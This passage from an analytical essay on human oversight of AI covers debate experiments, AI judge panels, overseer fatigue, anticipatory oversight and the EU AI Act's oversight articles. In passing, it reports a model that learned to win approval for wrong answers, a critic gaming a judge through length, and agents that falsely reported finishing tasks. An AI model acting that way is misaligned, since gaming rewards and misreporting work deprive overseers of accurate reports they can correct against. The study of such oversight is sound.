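Voting cannot correct a mistake that most jurors make. Suppose three pharmacists usually assume that the software uses the latest kidney result, and each therefore has only a 20% chance of noticing when it doesn't. A majority will catch the fault about 10% of the time. If one objection is enough to stop the change, they will catch it 49% of the time. But if each pharmacist wrongly objects to 10% of safe changes, the single-objection rule blocks 27% of safe changes, compared with 3% under majority voting. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they measured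 how people do on typical questions, not on those a clever debater would pick because most people get them wrong.

Confidence may be more useful for deciding which verdicts to act on. In the science experiments, people were right in 61.3% of all judgements after a debate, but in 74.0% of those where their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Raising that threshold to 85 hardly improved accuracy and left only 27.6% of the judgements. A hospital could act on a pharmacist's confident verdicts and send the others to a specialist, although a quarter of the confident ones might still be wrong.

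This works only if people tend to be more confident when they are right, and a persuasive AI system can undermine that. Rahman and colleagues scored people's confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true (counted as 1 or 0). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after a debate but 0.335 after a consultancy, so after listening to one consultant they did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

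### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges are cheap and don't get tired, but the evidence about them is mixed. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as people. When Rahman and colleagues told it to adopt the background and beliefs of one human participant, and told the debaters about this persona, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. But it agreed with that participant on only 66% of the claims, which makes it a poor substitute for that person.

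In the science debates, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models' scores changed little. The larger models were weaker than the debater but started with much higher scores than the human judges, probably because they had learned the relevant facts in training. They therefore had less room to improve, and their high scores don't show that they could judge questions whose answers they hadn't learned.

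Panels of AI judges did not fix this. Seven copies of one model were no more accurate than three. When Carro and colleagues required three copies to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, partly because judges with the correct answer switched to the majority's answer. Discussion did raise the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges differed in both underlying model and assigned persona, so it isn't clear which kind of variety mattered.

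Debate may also be useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, but only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's speeches. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more. This is good evidence about AI judges, but it doesn't show that human judges would stay reliable under the same conditions.

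### The case for studying the judges

*AI alignment is a human problem*, an AISI paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that making AI systems behave as people want is largely a problem about people, and that cognitive and social science should play a major part in solving it. Developers rely on human judgement when they choose training data, collect preferences, audit systems and supervise them in use, yet they know little about how good those judgements are. The paper names five bottlenecks. People's judgements are biased and shift with the context, and their values differ and conflict. People can also attend to and review only so much, have trouble working out what would have happened in other circumstances (counterfactual reasoning), and often can't verify work outside their own field.

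The debate experiments give examples of several of these. In the detective stories, verdicts shifted with the style of an argument, and on the legal and surgical questions, people lacked the expertise to verify an answer. The people who took an empty search as proof failed at a kind of counterfactual reasoning, because they did not ask what they would have found if the answer had been wrong. The experiments did not test conflicts of values, because every question had a known answer.

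Experiments on human judges should study weaknesses that are likely to last, such as deferring to a system that is usually right, rather than how people react to any one model. These experiments take months, and a result about judging GPT-4 may not hold for its successors. The delay could also be a reason for developers to replace human judgement with automatic checks wherever they can, though people would still have to choose the checks.

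The most useful missing experiment would be to train AI debaters to persuade human judges and measure whether the judges become more or less accurate as the debaters improve. In the human experiments described here, the AI systems followed written instructions and had no such training, so they had not learned from thousands of earlier verdicts which false claims people tend to believe.

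## Working conditions and legal duties of overseers

Each person in the detective-story experiment judged only one debate, whereas an overseer has to judge requests all day, often for months. Every request uses some of the overseer's cognitive capacity for the day, so an explanation that works for the first request may fail for the fiftieth.

### The fiftieth request

Suppose the hospital's agent sends the pharmacist fifty requests a day, and her other duties leave her about four hours to review them. Spending ten minutes on each would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, so she has only about five minutes per request. In ten minutes, she could read all 20 steps that a rival critic had picked out and would have a 56% chance of catching a flaw. In five minutes, she can read only ten of those steps, so her chance falls to 28%, even if she never gets tired or bored.

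An overseer will probably get tired. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who receive repeated requests from an agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many of these people are also trying to get their own work done with the agent's help. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming code is correct because it passes its tests.

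People with little time don't always use it well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which groups of three had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. The groups often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases.

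Reducing the number of requests can help more than shortening each explanation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance on what an agent may do without approval. If the hospital let its agent rename files and reformat logs without asking, perhaps only ten of the fifty requests would remain, and the pharmacist would have about 25 minutes for each. She could read all 20 steps and still have time for the worked cases. However, whoever sorts the requests may let some flawed changes through. On these figures, sorting helps as long as more than half of the flawed changes still reach her, because she is twice as likely to catch the ones she sees.

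Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as a single batch. This lets a reviewer compare related actions, which is hard when they arrive hours apart.

### Losing skill, and ways to support overseers

An overseer's skill can fade over months, whereas attention recovers after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues warn that someone who learns a task with an agent's help may never become expert enough to notice its mistakes. Experts also rely on AI too much just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. The pharmacist is in a similar position when an explanation involves code. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but we can infer little from it about how well an overseer can review an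 agent's actions after a year in the job.

Besides training and shifts, Mitchell and colleagues suggest making people think before they approve, which takes time. For example, a reviewer can record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor her. If this took the pharmacist a minute per request on a fifty-request day, she would have four minutes left to read each one, enough for eight steps. Even if the exercise made her notice every flaw in the steps she read, instead of 80% of them, she would still catch only 28% of all flaws. With 25 minutes per request, she could easily spare the minute. Such exercises therefore suit a few dangerous requests better than a long queue.

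Employers can also look for signs that people have stopped reviewing properly. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether people disagree with the agent less often over time, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, because a reviewer may get faster through practice and disagree less because the agent has improved. Planted errors can help distinguish these causes from careless review. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to rate performance. Reviewers may also learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving the page open longer.

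Breaks, job rotation and audits still work when the overseer's judgement has declined. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to drop targets that reward high output, and to bar anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months overseeing an AI learning assistant that discussed statistics exercises with 159 students. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. There were 2,493 interactions, so the tutors skipped most of them.

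The tutors complained mainly that the work was repetitive, that it gave them no connection with students, and that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. One tutor called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They found the amount of work manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did it.

In week nine, Faas and colleagues added five features to the interface. They also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' feedback up to that point.

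| Change | Intended benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations | More variety and control, lighter load | Tutors valued it, though the work remained repetitive |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Contact with colleagues | Tutors valued the sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' feedback | A clearer idea of how well they were doing | Helpful, but tutors wanted comments more often |
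| Saving conversations for later | More control, lighter load | Little sign of either, though one tutor used it to discuss cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Contact with students | Little sense of contact, because students were anonymous and could not reply |
| Revised assistant | More variety, visible effect of feedback | Welcome, but it happened only once |

After these changes, all but one of the tutors felt more competent at the task. However, all but one rated their connection with other people the same as before or lower. Faas and colleagues suspect that the sharing page made tutors notice that the work had lacked this connection. The tutors also still doubted that their feedback mattered, and better screens were unlikely to reassure them while the assistant so rarely changed in response to it.

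The study was small, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, at a busy time of the semester. Faas and colleagues asked how the work felt but did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, so the features tutors liked may not have made them better overseers. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, for instance, but Faas and colleagues warn that an overseer who learns from a system may become less able to judge it independently.

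The tutors also gave contradictory feedback, because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can only display a standard, so the teaching staff or the system's provider has to choose it. The pharmacist, however, already has a standard in the hospital's dosing table.

### What an explanation can supply

The tutors had little power to change the assistant. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: power to intervene, access to relevant knowledge, self-control and intentions that fit the job. In their view, a person who meets the first three is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and also has the right intentions.

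In Sterz and colleagues' list of what helps and hinders overseers, measures that make a system understandable improve only access to knowledge, while exhaustion damages knowledge, self-control and intentions.

An overseer also needs to know what she can do about a risk. A pharmacist who learns of a dangerous dose from a half-page explanation needs to know how to stop the software change or restore the old version. Even with a perfect explanation, she can't act if the stop button doesn't work, which Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", or if she has a right to refuse but the hospital ignores her refusals.

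Self-control includes being able to stay focused on the task. A short explanation takes less attention to read, but it can't make dull work interesting. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

Employers can do more than explanations can to encourage the right intentions in overseers. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Making overseers justify their decisions can encourage care, but if they have to file a report after every override and never after an approval, they have a reason to approve.

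These conditions also affect who deserves blame. If the pharmacist had three seconds per step, she lacked the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility, even if she signed the approval.

### Judging before the agent acts

An overseer could also make more of her judgments in advance, when she is rested and unhurried. Baum and colleagues proposed this in September 2026 and called it anticipatory oversight. In their example, a researcher whose agent handles her messages writes down beforehand what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter, and when it must hand a decision back to her.

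She includes reasons because her rules will have exceptions. The agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not when the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues treat a reason as a default that further facts can defeat, and they doubt that anyone could list all those facts beforehand. An agent given the purpose of a rule is more likely to identify an exception that nobody wrote down.

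The pharmacist might write that the software must use the latest kidney result, because kidneys can fail within days, and that the agent must stop and ask if there is no result from the current admission. An agent that followed this instruction would not have reused a result from the last admission. Writing the instruction might take her two minutes, and it would apply to every later change. But she would think to write it only if she suspected the software might use an old result, and she has always assumed it wouldn't.

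Baum and colleagues describe a case that is even harder to foresee. The researcher's agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, such as a slot already being taken. Students who want supervision receive a disproportionate number of the refusals because they tend to ask at short notice. The researcher cares about mentoring and would object to this pattern, but she never wrote that preference down. She discovers the problem when she inspects the agent's records, after the students have missed their meetings.

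Baum and colleagues accept that no list of reasons will be complete, so they suggest testing drafts on simulated cases and revising them after each inspection. This is reasonable for managing correspondence, but a hospital might discover a missing reason only after the software had injured a patient. Telling the agent to stop in unfamiliar situations helps only if it recognises them as unfamiliar, and none of the refused meetings looked unusual. The agent also can't stop too often, because if it takes 1,000 actions a day and asks about 5% of them, the overseer is back to fifty requests.

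Another risk is an illusion of control, in which tidy rules and regular inspections satisfy a regulator without changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues reply that their criteria at least make the illusion easier to identify. One criterion is that a person must be able to inspect what the agent did, which is impossible if the record is a million justifications that nobody has time to read. Anticipatory oversight therefore still needs explanations suited to their readers. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet their criteria, and cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They would postpone using high-risk agents until those agents meet the criteria.

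### The overseer in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It divides responsibility for this oversight between providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable overseers to:

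- understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of possible automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

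Together, these articles cover power and knowledge fairly well, but neither limits how many decisions an overseer may face in a day or sets a minimum time for each. Article 26 requires "necessary support", which might include enough time, but doesn't define the term. A hospital could train the pharmacist, give her a working stop button and still send her fifty requests a day. Her best legal argument would be that this fails Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective. Sterz and colleagues point out that courts will have to decide what "effective" means in individual cases.

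The clause on automation bias seems to assume that overseers can resist a bias by being aware of it. There is some reason to doubt this, since urging people to be especially attentive did nothing to prevent the vigilance decrement in the research that Klein and Feltmate reviewed. Sterz and colleagues find the clause out of place because it singles out one bias and omits others, along with problems such as exhaustion. They also note that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. The problem with the dosing software was its input, an out-of-date kidney result.

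Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with both articles. Providers would build agents that can follow reasons and exceptions written by deployers. But Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether a hospital that wrote such instructions would be modifying the system substantially enough to take on a provider's duties as well.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI embedded in products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing association. High-risk dosing software could fall into either group, depending on whether it counts as part of a medical device.

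### Whether people can do the job

In 2022 Ben Green, who had analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, criticised rules that rely on human oversight. Sterz and colleagues report that Green and other critics find little evidence that people can reliably supervise AI systems, or that people and AI together make better decisions than either would alone. Training and confidence scores have helped only inconsistently. Oversight rules could also do harm, because a person nominally in charge can make a flawed system look acceptable. Green wants institutions to have evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to do so.

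Sterz and colleagues reply that people do sometimes catch automated errors and that good design can help. In one design, the system offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, this led to more accurate decisions than letting people choose from all possible answers. Such results show that Green's criticism doesn't apply to every kind of oversight, but not that a pharmacist can review fifty software changes a day, so a hospital would still need the kind of evidence he asks for.

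In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that some oversight may be humanly impossible, but they think not every overseer has to improve on the AI's overall performance. Some only have to take over when a system fails, and others have to detect its errors. The lack of evidence that humans and AI make better decisions together therefore matters less to a hospital that wants its pharmacist to catch dangerous doses, although she still has to be able to catch them.

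Gaube and colleagues also propose dividing oversight among several people. A radiologist might correct one patient's report while a developer watches for declining accuracy across many reports and a compliance officer orders retraining if necessary. This reduces the radiologist's burden, but the developer may need to see many bad reports before noticing a pattern, so a person or an automatic check still has to catch dangerous errors, such as a lethal dose, the first time they occur.

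Another reply to Green is that Article 14 governs how systems are designed. If nobody can oversee a system effectively, perhaps the system is unfit for use and the rule is sound. Baum and colleagues take roughly this view as a matter of ethics, but leave open whether using such a system would break the law. This seems the best answer to Green in principle, but in practice it depends on regulators testing whether overseers succeed. If regulators check only for a stop button and a training certificate, Green's worry about overseers in name only remains.

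A hospital could run such a test by planting faults early and late in the pharmacist's day. Suppose she catches 80% of them in the morning. To have a four in five chance of detecting a fall to 60% by late afternoon, the hospital would need to plant about 80 faults in total for each time of day. Planting one of each per working day would take about four months. Staff would have to remove any fault she missed before it reached a patient. Frequent planted faults might also keep her more alert than usual, and the test would then underestimate how much her reviews normally worsen by the afternoon.
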